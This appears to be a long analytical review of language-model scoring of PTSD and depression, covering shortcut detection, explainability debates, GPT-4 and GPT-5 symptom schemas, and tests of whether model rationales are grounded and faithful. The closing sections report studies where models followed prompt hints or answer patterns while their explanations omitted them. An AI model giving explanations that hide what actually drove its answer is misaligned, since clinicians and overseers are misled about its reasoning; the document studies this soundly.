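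Performance tests can do more than compare scores with one questionnaire in one sample. In the first clinic, for example, anyone who also measured distress could easily tell the two imaginary scorers apart, because scorer B correlates with distress at .70 and scorer A at .34 (.49 × .70). Among equally distressed people, scorer A correlates with PTSD severity at .37 and scorer B at zero.

But this assumes that the distress questionnaire measures distress perfectly. If it correlates at .80 with distress itself, adjusting for it leaves scorer B with a partial correlation of .26 with PTSD severity, even though scorer B does not track PTSD at all. A positive partial correlation is therefore weak evidence that a scorer tracks PTSD unless the correlation is large. Kaliosis and colleagues found a large one, .553. By the same arithmetic, a pure distress scorer could have produced their results only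 if their negative-affect questionnaire correlated with distress at about .55, which would be poor for an established questionnaire. Their model's scores could still reflect a mix of PTSD and distress.

Discriminant tests also need people in whom the two conditions differ. In DAIC-WOZ, PHQ-8 scores and PTSD severity correlate at .84, so a good measure of either will agree well with the other. Only 4 percent of Lin's depression scorers tracked depression significantly more closely than PTSD, and Lin concludes that the data cannot show whether the scorers separate the two. The one hint of a problem was that, among people below the depression cut-off, the scorers flagged those with more PTSD symptoms more often than their PHQ-8 scores predicted.

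Testing a model at a new site can expose an unsuspected shortcut. *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (Ishikawa and Duke, 2026) confirmed that a published model for detecting depression in Chinese interviews had an F1 of about .95 on the dataset its developers had used. On MODMA, another Chinese dataset, its macro-F1 was .265. Two versions of an Italian model also scored exactly .265 on the same 36 people, which suggests that all three gave everyone the same label.

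The Chinese model also became worse at ranking people, with its AUC falling from .98 to .67, so a badly placed cut-off, which would leave the ranking intact, cannot fully explain the collapse. These figures show that the model had relied on something specific to the first dataset, but not what it was. Datasets can differ in their languages, interviews, patients and definitions of depression.

Testing a model at a new site helps only if the patterns it may rely on are different there. Scorer B would still score accurately at any clinic where distress and PTSD are as closely related as in the first one, and a model that depends on Ellie's follow-up questions could do so wherever interviewers follow the same script.

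Researchers can isolate the effect of the interview by interviewing the same people in two ways. In *"Mirror" Large Language Model Evaluations of Depression are Criterion Contaminated*, Li, Hussain and colleagues (2025) recorded 110 people recruited at a university, first in a life-history interview and then in a structured interview about each symptom of depression. The answers to the structured interview also determined each person's reference score. GPT-4 Turbo's estimates correlated with that score at .90 when it read the structured interview and at .57 when it read the life history. The two sets of estimates correlated about equally, at .53 and .55, with the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire that participants had filled in separately. Most of the structured interview's apparent advantage came from the model reading the answers that had produced the reference score.

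A more direct test is to edit a transcript and see whether the score changes. If the man who takes the long way round to avoid seeing the disaster site said instead that he does so because of roadworks, his avoidance score should fall, even though the sentence would be about as cheerful as before. If he added that his divorce had left him miserable, his PTSD score should rise only a little. Some increase might be justified because PTSD includes negative mood, so a clinician would have to judge how much is too much. Scorer B would fail both tests. Edits provide stronger evidence than correlations because the researcher changes one thing and holds the rest constant, but someone has to think of each edit first.

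Ishikawa and Duke ran a similar test without rewriting any text. They used a language model to find passages with many and with few references to depressive symptoms in the same person's E-DAIC interview, then gave both to a text-based depression detector. Its estimated probability of depression was .42 higher for the symptom-heavy passages, while the estimate from a model that used voice recordings barely changed. The person was equally depressed in both passages, so the text model's estimate depends heavily on whether the conversation turns to symptoms. This isn't necessarily a flaw, because talking about symptoms is relevant evidence.

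The table applies three of these tests to the imaginary scorer B and to the shortcut in Ellie's questions.

| | Would it expose scorer B? | Would it expose the interviewer shortcut? | What must researchers suspect beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminant test | Yes, with a good measure of distress | Probably not, if the follow-up questions concern the right disorder | The rival condition |
| New site | Only if distress and PTSD are less closely related there | Only if interviewers there ask different questions | Nothing specific, but the site must differ in the right way |
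| Edited transcripts | Yes, if the edits separate distress from PTSD | Yes, if researchers remove or swap the questions | The particular cue |

### Tools that work for unknown reasons

Someone could accept all of this and still think that a model that has passed enough tests doesn't need to be looked inside. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviews 34 publications on whether clinical AI has to be explainable and finds no consensus. It presents the philosopher Alex John London as a leading opponent of that requirement. London argued in 2019 that doctors often don't know why their treatments work, and that careful testing is frequently more reliable than the theories offered to explain the results.

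Many examples from medicine support this view. Doctors have prescribed lithium for decades without a settled account of how it stabilises mood. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed removing more tissue would prevent breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed otherwise. On London's view, a clinic that chooses a less accurate model because it is easier to understand puts patients at risk.

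Explanations can also give false reassurance. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current explanation methods are unlikely to make decisions about individual patients more transparent or less biased. Health Exec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports a similar argument by Babic and colleagues, who call the impression left by a reason constructed after the fact "ersatz understanding". According to *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, clinicians seem worse at noticing a model's major errors when its explainability is emphasised. A plausible explanation of a wrong PTSD score could therefore make the error harder to notice.

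Defenders of explanation reply that drugs transfer to new settings better than models do. Blackman and Veerapen quote the example of a model for diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during training but could not grade many of the images taken in poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand. They answer that clinicians can judge such risks from how developers built and tested a tool, and that an explainable model may transfer badly too. They have a point, since Ishikawa and Duke discovered the Chinese model's failures purely by testing it. But Blackman and Veerapen's main suggestion, comparing a patient's demographics with those of the training data, would not have revealed the problem in DAIC-WOZ, which lay in the interviewer's behaviour.

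A better reply, to my mind the decisive one for severity scores, is that a treatment and a measurement make different claims.

Agreement between a model's scores and PCL scores does not directly establish that the model measures PTSD, whereas a trial showing that lithium prevents relapses directly establishes what patients want to know.

London's discussion of a well-known case supports this distinction. A model for pneumonia rated patients with asthma as less likely to die, because hospitals gave them more intensive care. Critics called the model misleading. London replied that it had correctly predicted the risk under normal care, and that using it for a different question would be the mistake. Likewise, if a clinic uses a PTSD score only to forecast who will need treatment next year, and has checked those forecasts among its own patients, it may not need to know how the model works. But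 if the clinic records the score as the severity of a patient's PTSD, it makes a claim that it did not test by checking the forecasts.

The need for explanation may also depend on the stakes. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* concludes that explanations matter more in some clinical uses than in others, for example when a tool is new. *"Just" accuracy?* argues that accuracy is not enough when clinicians allocate scarce care, because fair procedures require reasons that people can examine and challenge. Blackman and Veerapen respond that a human who makes the final decision can provide those reasons. For a waiting list ordered by PTSD scores, that person can do so only if they have reasons other than the score.

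Ghassemi and colleagues' criticism concerns explanations of decisions about individual patients. Researchers can also check a model for shortcuts before any clinic uses it, which doesn't require a clinician to trust an explanation while treating a patient. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* recommends studying the structure a network develops during training. On a small scale, Burdisso and colleagues combined performance scores with evidence from inside a model. Their comparison of F1 scores showed that Ellie's words were sufficient for classification, and the GCN's word-level estimates showed which questions mattered.

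Evidence from inside a model can also be ambiguous. Joshi and colleagues point out that predicting a model's behaviour from its activations shows that the activations contain relevant information, but not that the model uses it. A pattern of activations that predicts PTSD scores might represent general distress, for the same reason that scorer B could be mistaken for scorer A.

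## Inferring a model's picture of a disorder from its scores

In machine behaviour analysis, researchers have a model score every symptom of a disorder in many texts, then analyse how the scores relate to one another, as psychologists do with people's answers to a questionnaire. The method needs only the model's outputs, so it works on closed models such as GPT-5, whose activations researchers cannot record. The result is a symptom schema, the pattern of relations among symptoms that researchers infer from the scores. In a schema for PTSD, for instance, scores for nightmares and poor sleep might rise and fall together while scores for avoidance vary independently.

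The most complete example is *Explaining GPTs' Schema of Depression* (2025), in which Ganesan, Eijsbroek and colleagues analysed GPT-4's scores for 955 short essays and then repeated the analysis with GPT-5. They used only the numerical scores, except when they checked the words GPT-4 cited as evidence.

### Nine scores for each essay

The essays came from adults in the UK and the US who joined a study through Prolific, an online recruitment platform. About a quarter reported a diagnosis of major depression, and another quarter generalised anxiety disorder. Each person wrote at least a paragraph about whether they had been depressed over the past two weeks, then filled in the PHQ-9.

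The prompt lists the nine PHQ-9 symptoms and sets out three steps. GPT-4 first gives a score from 0 to 3 to each symptom that the essay clearly mentions, and quotes the relevant words. It then estimates scores for the remaining symptoms, taking those first scores into account. Finally, it adds up all the scores.

One writer described carrying all the domestic and financial responsibilities at home and avoiding people in case "the mask might slip". GPT-4 gave 2 points for depressed mood and 2 for worthlessness, with a quotation for each. The other 5 of its 9 points were guesses. It found no clear mention of loss of interest, poor sleep, fatigue, appetite changes or psychomotor symptoms (moving or speaking unusually slowly, or being unusually restless), but gave 1 point for each. It also labelled the total "moderate", although the PHQ-9's moderate range starts at 10.

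Across all the essays, about 74 percent of GPT-4's symptom scores were guesses of this kind. Much of the schema therefore describes how GPT-4 guesses when information is missing, rather than how it interprets what people wrote.

### Agreement on each symptom

Two psychology experts scored 209 of the essays by a similar procedure. GPT-4's totals correlated at .81 with the experts' totals and at .70 with the writers' own PHQ-9 totals. The experts' totals correlated with the writers' at .68, so GPT-4 tracked self-report about as well as the experts did. GPT-4 and the experts unsurprisingly agreed more with each other than with the writers, since both had only the essays, while the writers also knew what they had left out.

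GPT-4's scores agreed with self-report much more closely for some symptoms than for others. The correlation was .69 for depressed mood, but only .31 for suicidal thoughts and .23 for psychomotor symptoms. The experts' correlations were .66, .30 and .14. Since the experts struggled with the same symptoms, the essays probably contained little information about them.

Even a good correlation for one symptom doesn't show that a model distinguishes it from the others. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) found a similar problem in the scoring of second-language writing. GPT-4.1's complexity scores correlated at .848 with the reference complexity scores, but its overall quality scores correlated with those same reference scores at .927. Qualities of writing tend to rise together, so an accurate overall score predicts each of them. Similarly, GPT-4's fatigue scores might agree with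 self-reported fatigue (.59) only because people with more severe depression are usually more tired.

### Suicidal thoughts and psychomotor symptoms

Ganesan and colleagues next correlated every pair of symptoms, separately in GPT-4's scores and in the self-reports. GPT-4's correlations ranged from .23 to .78 and mostly resembled those in the self-reports. The main exceptions were suicidal thoughts, which correlated too weakly with the other symptoms in GPT-4's scores, and psychomotor symptoms, which correlated too strongly.

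One interpretation is that GPT-4's schema treats suicidality as somewhat separate from depression and psychomotor symptoms as central to it. But the distribution of the scores suggests a more mundane explanation. GPT-4 gave 88 percent of writers a 0 for suicidal thoughts, whereas 60 percent of them gave themselves a 0. A score that is nearly always 0 can't correlate strongly with one that usually isn't. If the only distinction is between zero and non-zero scores, and a share $p_1$ of people have a non-zero score on the rarer symptom and $p_2$ on the more common one, the highest possible correlation is

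$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_2(1-p_1)}}$$

GPT-4 gave non-zero scores 12 percent of the time for suicidal thoughts and 75 percent of the time for depressed mood. If scores could only be zero or non-zero, the correlation between the two symptoms could be at most .21. In the self-reports, the non-zero shares were 40 and 76 percent, which would allow a correlation of up to .45. The real scores have four levels, so their correlations can exceed these limits, but the many zeros would still tend to weaken GPT-4's correlations.

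Most of those zeros probably reflect what people chose to write about. GPT-4 found clear mentions of suicidal thoughts in only about 53 essays. Its scores correlated with self-report at .75 in those essays and at .21 in the rest. *ADAPTS* (2026) also suggests that models can score this symptom well when they have the information. It tested models on a depression scale that clinicians complete from an interview. The interview normally includes a question about suicide, and Gemini Pro's scores for the suicide item correlated with the human ratings at .866.

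Psychomotor symptoms show the opposite pattern. GPT-4 found them in only about 32 essays but gave 47 percent of writers a non-zero score, almost always a 1. A similar share of writers, 45 percent, reported such symptoms, but they were often not the ones GPT-4 had scored above zero. GPT-4 estimated nearly all of these scores from the rest of the essay and the other symptoms, so a strong correlation with those symptoms was to be expected.

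Still, under the same instruction, GPT-4 often gave a 1 for unmentioned psychomotor symptoms but usually a 0 for unmentioned suicidal thoughts. It may be reasonable not to attribute suicidal thoughts to someone without evidence. But a clinician who saw a 0 on that item would still have to ask about suicidal thoughts, because 40 percent of these writers reported at least some.

### Item ranks from a Rasch model

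The third analysis places each symptom on a scale of depression severity. It uses a Rasch model, a statistical model that psychologists also use to compare the difficulty of test questions. In its simplest form, the chance that person *p* has a non-zero score on symptom *i* depends only on the person's severity, $\theta_p$, and the symptom's location, $b_i$:

$$P(\text{score}_{pi} > 0) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_p - b_i)}}$$

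A person whose severity equals a symptom's location has a 50 percent chance of a non-zero score on it, and a person one unit more severe has a 73 percent chance. Symptoms with a low location appear even in mild depression, while those with a high location appear mainly in severe depression. The table ranks the symptoms from lowest to highest location and gives the share of people with a non-zero score on each.

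| | Rank, self-report | Rank, GPT-4 | Rank, GPT-5 | Non-zero, self-report | Non-zero, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | 1 | 2 | 3 | 85% | 71% |
| Depressed mood | 2 | 1 | 1 | 76% | 75% |
| Loss of interest | 3 | 3 | 2 | 76% | 72% |
| Sleep | 4 | 4 | 6 | 75% | 65% |
| Worthlessness or guilt | 5 | 6 | 4 | 71% | 57% |
| Concentration | 6 | 5 | 5 | 72% | 64% |
| Appetite | 7 | 8 | 9 | 69% | 43% |
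| Psychomotor symptoms | 8 | 7 | 8 | 45% | 47% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 9 | 9 | 7 | 40% | 12% |

GPT-4's ranks never differ from the self-report ranks by more than one place. But the ranks depend almost entirely on how many people have a non-zero score, so this match is less informative than it looks. Ranks also hide the size of the differences. Suicidal thoughts come last in both lists, even though people reported them more than three times as often as GPT-4 scored them above 0. Ganesan and colleagues also describe some symptoms as better than others at distinguishing levels of severity, but a Rasch model can't show this because it assumes that all symptoms distinguish severity equally well and differ only in location.

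### From mentioned symptoms to unmentioned ones

Ganesan and colleagues then examined how GPT-4 estimates the symptoms that an essay does not mention. For each symptom *i*, they selected the essays without a clear mention of it and fitted a regression to GPT-4's estimates:

$$s_i^{\text{imp}} = \sum_{j \neq i} \beta_j \, s_j^{\text{exp}}$$

Here $s_i^{\text{imp}}$ is the estimated score for the unmentioned symptom, and $s_j^{\text{exp}}$ is the score for a symptom *j* that the essay mentions. The coefficient $\beta_j$ is how much higher the estimate is for each additional point on symptom *j*, if the scores for the other mentioned symptoms stay the same.

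For suicidal thoughts, the coefficients of depressed mood and loss of interest were between .10 and .17. If these are points on the 0-to-3 scale, raising the mentioned symptom from 0 to 3 adds 0.3 to about 0.5 points to the estimate for suicidal thoughts. That increase alone would not reliably turn a 0 into a 1, which fits the large number of zeros.

GPT-4's estimates for sleep and fatigue rose with many other symptoms, while those for worthlessness rose only with depressed mood. The paper presents these patterns as new hypotheses about how symptoms affect one another. The patterns are better evidence about GPT-4 than about depression, because the regressions contain only GPT-4's scores.

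The coefficients have a weakness even as evidence about GPT-4, because most essays mention only a few symptoms, which leaves most of the predictors missing for most people. The researchers filled each gap with the average score for that symptom. A writer who still enjoys everything gets the same value for loss of interest as one who has lost all interest, if neither mentions it. The coefficient for psychomotor symptoms rests on at most 32 essays, compared with about 920 for depressed mood. Because the averages hide most of the variation in the rarer symptoms, depressed mood can also appear to have effects that really belong to them. This may partly explain why worthlessness seems to depend on depressed mood alone, but it can't be the whole explanation, since several other symptoms did show effects on sleep and fatigue.

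A bleak essay could also raise both the depressed-mood score and the sleep estimate without either affecting the other. Researchers could test this by giving the model the same essay with a partly completed form and changing only the depressed-mood score on the form. If the sleep estimate changed, the depressed-mood score would have affected it.

### What changed with GPT-5

GPT-5's totals correlated with self-report at .68, compared with .70 for GPT-4. Its correlations were lower for every symptom, although the study marks none of these differences as statistically significant. The symptoms were less closely related to each other in GPT-5's scores than in the self-reports. The symptoms' Rasch ranks also moved further from the self-report ranks, with suicidal thoughts seventh instead of ninth (the paper's table lists this as no change).

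Nearly all of the decline came from unmentioned symptoms, as the averages in the last row show.

| | GPT-4: mentioned in | Correlation if mentioned | If not | GPT-5: mentioned in | Correlation if mentioned | If not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood | 96% | .70 | .44 | 89% | .74 | .51 |
| Sleep | 11% | .52 | .43 | 12% | .53 | .35 |
| Appetite | 5% | .47 | .33 | 6% | .70 | .20 |
| Psychomotor symptoms | 3% | .33 | .24 | 5% | .04 | .11 |
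| Suicidal thoughts | 6% | .75 | .21 | 13% | .70 | .05 |
| Average of all nine | 26% | .57 | .39 | 24% | .56 | .30 |

Ganesan and colleagues attribute GPT-5's lower agreement with self-report to the change in schema. For suicidal thoughts, at least, there may be a simpler explanation. GPT-5 found mentions of them in about 124 essays, more than twice as many as GPT-4. If the additional essays contained only hints, GPT-4 had those hints to use when it scored the unmentioned group. GPT-5 would have moved those essays to the mentioned group, leaving almost no evidence in the rest. Its correlation in the unmentioned group could then be lower because it found more of the evidence, not because it guessed worse.

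### Subscales and totals for PTSD

The evidence for PTSD is much thinner and comes from the four symptom-group scores in Kaliosis and colleagues' World Trade Center study. The four scores from their best open-weight configuration correlated with one another at .53 on average. The participants' own scores for the same groups correlated at .71.

The lower figure is not necessarily a fault. Each participant answers all the PCL items in one sitting, and anyone who tends to give high or low answers will do so for every group of items, which raises the correlations. The model might also distinguish avoidance from dysphoria more sharply than the participants did. Or it might have incomplete information. Someone who mentions irritability but not nightmares would get a high score for one group and a low score for another, whatever their actual symptoms.

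Without example patients, the single total correlated more strongly with the PCL than the sum of the four groups did for seven of the eight prompt versions. The gap was largest when the prompt described the study's context (.470 compared with .402).

Kaliosis and colleagues suggest that scoring the groups separately adds noise, which then accumulates in the total. But random errors in four scores partly cancel when researchers add the scores together. Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently the parts of a scale go together, can be calculated from the number of parts, *k*, and their average correlation, $\bar r$:

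$$\alpha = \frac{k\bar r}{1 + (k-1)\bar r}$$

With four groups, alpha is .82 for the model's scores and .91 for the self-reports. So the model's total would still be fairly consistent.

Consistency is also a poor guide to accuracy. In Lin's study of 880 depression scorers, the median internal consistency (alpha) was .91, about the same as the .911 that *SIGMA* (2026) reports for people's own PHQ-8 answers. Yet across the scorers, alpha had a correlation of only .02 with how well they identified people with depression. A model can base every symptom score on one overall impression, which makes the scores consistent even if the impression is wrong.

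The two PTSD prompts differ in more than the number of scores. Four ratings from 0 to 4 allow only 17 totals if weighted equally, while the single-total prompt allows 69. Equal weighting would also count avoidance as much as dysphoria, although the PCL has only two items about avoidance. The single-total prompt also includes an instruction to consider the patient's emotional tone, so a model that rated only general distress could do well on that prompt.

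The advantage of a single total doesn't seem to be general either. When Lin's depression scorers answered with digits, summing the symptom scores and asking directly for a total gave the same median AUC (.78), although the sums gave higher scores in eight of the eleven models. The PTSD result is therefore weak evidence that models represent PTSD as a single dimension.

### How the prompt shapes the schema

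A schema may reflect the questionnaire more than the people the model is scoring, because the prompt names the symptoms and usually describes them in the questionnaire's own words. *COMPASS 2.0* (Lin, 2026) tested this with interviews of 275 people. The relations among symptoms in the model-derived scores resembled the similarities in wording among the questionnaire items more than the relations among symptoms in people's answers. The planned tests found no structure in the scores beyond the wording. A model might therefore score fatigue and poor sleep alike because their descriptions have similar meanings, whatever the patient said.

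Lin also assigned each participant someone else's questionnaire answers, and the symptom structure in the model-derived scores still resembled the structure in the self-reports. The same would happen in Ganesan and colleagues' comparison, because they calculated one set of symptom correlations from GPT-4's scores and another from the self-reports, and neither calculation depends on which questionnaire belongs to which essay. The two sets could match perfectly even if GPT-4's scores were wrong for every individual. Only the correlations between GPT-4's scores and the same person's answers can rule this out. In Lin's study, scores matched to the right person reflected general distress more than specific symptoms.

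The order of the scores can matter too. GPT-4 writes all nine in one output, so each score becomes part of the input for the next. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 rate news summaries for four qualities in a single output. Its scores for coherence and factual consistency correlated at .979, compared with .315 for human raters.

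Later results are less extreme. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested 12 models on student essays and found no credible evidence that a general impression affected their sub-scores more than those of trained human graders. But when six of the models scored each quality in a separate request, the median correlation between sub-scores, after accounting for overall quality, fell from .31 to .16. Researchers could likewise ask models to score depression one symptom at a time. They could also vary the order of the symptoms. *Rating the Raters* (2026) includes a check for order effects in its Rasch analysis of how models rate written comments.

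Researchers also choose how the model should score unmentioned symptoms. In Lin's study of 880 scorers, telling models to rate unmentioned symptoms as absent lowered the share of people flagged as depressed by a median of 27 percentage points. Under that rule, GPT-4 would presumably have given nearly everyone a 0 for psychomotor symptoms, and the strong correlations between those symptoms and others would have largely disappeared.

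A schema also applies only to the model version that produced it. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and in every pair the newer model scored more leniently or more severely than the older one, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Researchers studying a closed model would have to repeat the analysis whenever the provider replaces the model.

### Different computations behind the same schema

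Even a schema that held up under different prompts would describe a model's outputs, not the computation behind them. Suppose a model estimates only how depressed someone is overall, and each symptom score depends on that estimate plus unrelated noise. If two symptom scores correlate with the overall estimate at $\lambda_i$ and $\lambda_j$, they correlate with each other at

$$r_{ij} = \lambda_i \lambda_j$$

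With values of .8 and .7, the correlation is .56, although the model has no separate representation of either symptom. Another model might produce the same correlation by representing low mood and poor sleep separately and using the first to estimate the second. Researchers can tell these models apart by looking for symptoms in the activations, as Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) do in *Interpretable Symptom Vectors for Depression in a Large Language Model*. Outsiders can't do this with closed models such as GPT-4 and GPT-5.

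## Whether a model's written reasons explain its score

GPT-4 and GPT-5 can write reasons, or rationales, for their scores, and these are the closest outsiders can get to seeing the computation. A rationale is grounded if the patient's words support it, and faithful if it states what produced the score.

Suppose a model gives a 3 for avoidance to the man who takes the long way round, and writes as its reason that he does so to avoid seeing the disaster site. This matches the transcript. But when researchers delete his sentence about the detour and run the model again, it still gives a 3, because it gives a 3 to nearly everyone who sounds that unhappy. The detour therefore played no part in the score, even though the model gave it as the reason.

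A reason can also be faithful but not grounded. A model might write that the man has nightmares, which he never mentioned, and then give a higher re-experiencing score because that sentence has become part of its input. A clinician with the transcript could catch this error, but rereading the transcript would not reveal that a grounded reason was unfaithful.

### The 359 claims in the World Trade Center study

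Kaliosis and colleagues checked the rationales that Llama-3.1 70B wrote for 50 of their transcripts. GPT-5 split the rationales into 359 claims, leaving out the scores. Three graduate students then judged whether the patient's words in the transcript supported each claim and whether the model's inference was correct.

| | Majority said yes | At least one annotator said no | Average agreement between two annotators | Krippendorff's alpha |
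|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the patient's words support the claim? | 95.3% | 9.2% | 94.8% | .424 |
| Is the inference correct? | 88.6% | 18.9% | 90.9% | .575 |

Most of the supported claims repeated something the patient had said directly. Only 6.4 percent of all claims were reasonable inferences from what the patient said.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects agreement for chance, so 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement. It is much lower than the raw agreement here because annotators answered yes for nearly every claim. Had they answered yes at random in the same proportion, they would still have agreed on about 91 percent of the claims in the first row. Their judgment that most claims were supported is therefore more trustworthy than their judgments about which few were unsupported.

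The annotators judged by majority vote that 41 claims contained an incorrect inference, but that only 13 lacked support in the transcript. They reached no majority about support for four claims, so at least 24 drew a wrong conclusion from something the patient said or implied. A clinician who checked only whether the patient had made the underlying statement would miss these errors.

The researchers also asked annotators whether the severity assessment was too low, too high or appropriate, but dropped this third question because agreement was close to chance (alpha = .038). It came closest to testing whether the reasons justify the score, so the study leaves that open. The annotators' difficulty isn't surprising, since patients often don't say how severe a symptom is.

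Kaliosis and colleagues call this an analysis of faithfulness, a term whose usage varies. *A Gold Standard Dataset and Evaluation Framework for Depression Detection and Explanation* (2025) applies it to agreement between a model's explanations and clinical reasoning. The Kaliosis study tested grounding, because its annotators only compared claims with transcripts, and nobody changed a transcript or a rationale and ran the model again. One sample claim in the instructions for GPT-5 mentions stressors including a death in the family, health issues and COVID-19. That claim could be true of a patient whether or not the bereavement affected the PTSD score. The annotation also couldn't detect omissions. If a score depended mostly on a gloomy tone that the rationale never mentioned, every claim in the rationale could still pass.

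### Quotations that don't support the score

Even grounding a model's reasons in the text requires more than accurate quotation. *From Relevant Posts to Attributable Spans* (Manduru and Domeniconi, 2026) used a model to extract evidence of depression from Reddit posts and kept a passage only if it appeared word for word in the post. One passage it kept was "they get really violent", which the model had labeled as evidence of the writer's own agitation, but the post was about children at a mental health clinic where the writer worked.

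Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *EviDial*, looked at whether depression interviews contain enough evidence for the scores models give. They tested three smaller commercial models on 87 participant-symptom pairs. Depending on the model and prompt, 69 to 97 percent of the correct predictions lacked sufficient evidence in the transcript. Requiring a decisive quotation from the patient didn't help. The share of all predictions that were correct but unsupported was 48 to 49 percent without that requirement and 47 to 54 percent with it.

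The standard was strict, and the automated labels never recorded sufficient evidence that a symptom was absent, so every correct "no" counted as unsupported. With human labels, the average was still 79 percent. If an interview never covers sleep, a model can still guess correctly that the patient sleeps well, but a faithful rationale would have to include the fact that this was a guess.

Another model may not check the grounding reliably. The researchers edited transcripts so that, for instance, a symptom belonged to someone else or the speaker took a statement back. Human annotators recognised the resulting state of the evidence 80 to 92 percent of the time, while individual models did so only 4 to 28 percent of the time.

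### Step-by-step prompting and reasoning effort

Kaliosis and colleagues also tested whether more reasoning makes PTSD scores more accurate. They told some models to think step by step before giving a score. For o3-mini and GPT-5, which generate reasoning before they answer, they set OpenAI's reasoning effort option to low, medium or high.

| | Change | Correlation with PCL | Mean absolute error |
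|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B | Step-by-step instruction | .426 → .412 | 10.95 → 11.59 |
| Llama-3.1 405B | Step-by-step instruction | .426 → .429 | 13.80 → 11.35 |
| gpt-oss 120B | Step-by-step instruction | .366 → .332 | 10.03 → 9.92 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Step-by-step instruction | .331 → .311 | 13.66 → 14.15 |
| o3-mini | Low → high effort | .388 → .422 | 9.56 → 8.23 |
| GPT-5 | Low → high effort | .438 → .451 | 8.18 → 7.72 |

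The step-by-step instruction had no consistent benefit. Its only statistically significant effects were a smaller error for the largest Llama and a larger one for GPT-4o-mini. High effort significantly improved both measures for o3-mini, whose reasoning grew from about 450 tokens to 2,240. GPT-5's gains were smaller and not significant. (The paper's text attributes the o3-mini results to GPT-4o-mini, but the table lists o3-mini.)

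The o3-mini result shows that generating more reasoning affects the scores, but not which statements in that reasoning matter or whether the extra computation alone explains the effect. OpenAI withholds the raw reasoning, so the researchers couldn't compare it with the reasons in the answer. A model could reach a better score through its hidden reasoning and then give a reason that had little to do with that reasoning.

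Llama-3.1 70B did not improve when it wrote reasons, but writing them may still have affected its scores. It might have raised some patients' scores and lowered others', with little change in the overall correlation. Comparing each patient's scores under the two prompts could show whether this happened.

Asking Llama-3.1 70B for evidence from the transcript improved its accuracy when it gave a single total. The correlation rose from .443 to .467, and the error fell from 11.02 to 10.39. Perhaps the request directs the model to relevant passages, but we can't tell from the accuracy figures whether those passages determined the score.

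### The words GPT-4 cited

Ganesan and colleagues tried to connect the evidence GPT-4 quoted with its depression scores. They extracted the quoted passages and identified words and short phrases that appeared unusually often inside or outside them. They then correlated the frequency of a word or phrase in each person's writing with GPT-4's total score for that person.

Of the 17 words and phrases typical of the quoted passages, 10 correlated significantly with the scores. Writers tended to get higher scores if they used "have been depressed" or "sleep" more often, and lower scores if they used "happy" more often. Among the words typical of the rest of the text, only "it" correlated significantly with the scores, and only weakly (.09). The researchers conclude that GPT-4 bases its scores mainly on the evidence it cites.

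We would expect this pattern if GPT-4 did so, but it would probably also appear if GPT-4 didn't. People who write "have been depressed" are usually more depressed, and their essays are probably bleaker in other ways. A model that responded only to the general bleakness would still give them higher scores. The writers' own PHQ-9 totals, which GPT-4 had no part in, would probably correlate with many of the same words.

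The comparison with uncited words is also a rather easy test to pass. The uncited words were mainly function words and neutral nouns such as "pandemic" and "home", which one wouldn't expect to track depression in anyone's scores. A harder test would use uncited passages that are as gloomy as the cited ones. To establish that the cited words affect the score, researchers would have to remove them and see whether the score changes.

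### Tests of reasoning on medical questions

Early researchers on explanations in mental health mostly asked people to judge them. In 2023, Yang, Ji and colleagues had people rate ChatGPT's explanations of its mental health classifications. This measured how good the explanations seemed but not whether they were faithful. The same year, Turpin, Michael and colleagues tested faithfulness more directly in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave models example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern.

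Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran similar tests on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 100 medical exam questions. The models gave up to five reasons for each answer and supported every reason with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blanked out one quotation at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10 percent of these deletions changed the answer.

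The other 90 percent of the reasons may still have been faithful. If several clues point to the same diagnosis, a model can use all of them and still give the same answer when one is missing. One question, for example, describes a baby with recurrent infections, silver hair and unusual white blood cells. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that deleting one passage at a time gives only a lower bound on the influence of the reasons. They also found that deletions corrected wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoiled right ones, but this comparison is weak because GPT-5 had answered only eight questions incorrectly.

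Their test with hints gave a clearer result. When the prompt contained a line naming a wrong option as correct, the models chose that option 74 to 85 percent of the time. GPT-5 and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it in 51 percent of cases. It is reasonable for a model to use a direct statement in its prompt, but an explanation that omits the statement leaves out the main cause of the answer.

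The models were also given examples in which the correct option was always B, much like those in Turpin's test. They wrongly chose B on only 1 or 2 percent of the new questions. Their explanations didn't mention the pattern, but it had hardly any influence on their answers.

*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models, most of them small, by editing details in medical questions, such as changing "reports fever" to "does not report fever" or swapping "acute" and "chronic". Among the 11 open models, the reasoning did not mention the edit and the answer stayed the same in 72.9 percent of cases. Llama-3.1 8B still discussed acute mountain sickness after the question was changed to be about the chronic form.

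Keeping the same answer after an edit was usually reasonable, because clinicians judged that the original answer remained defensible after 98.5 percent of the edits they checked. A model might also take a detail into account without mentioning it. The reasoning mentioned the edit in 10.5 percent of cases, but in about another 17 percent, the answer changed and the reasoning didn't mention the edit. The open models always chose the most probable token, so random variation can't explain those changes. Two of the 11 models account for about half of them.

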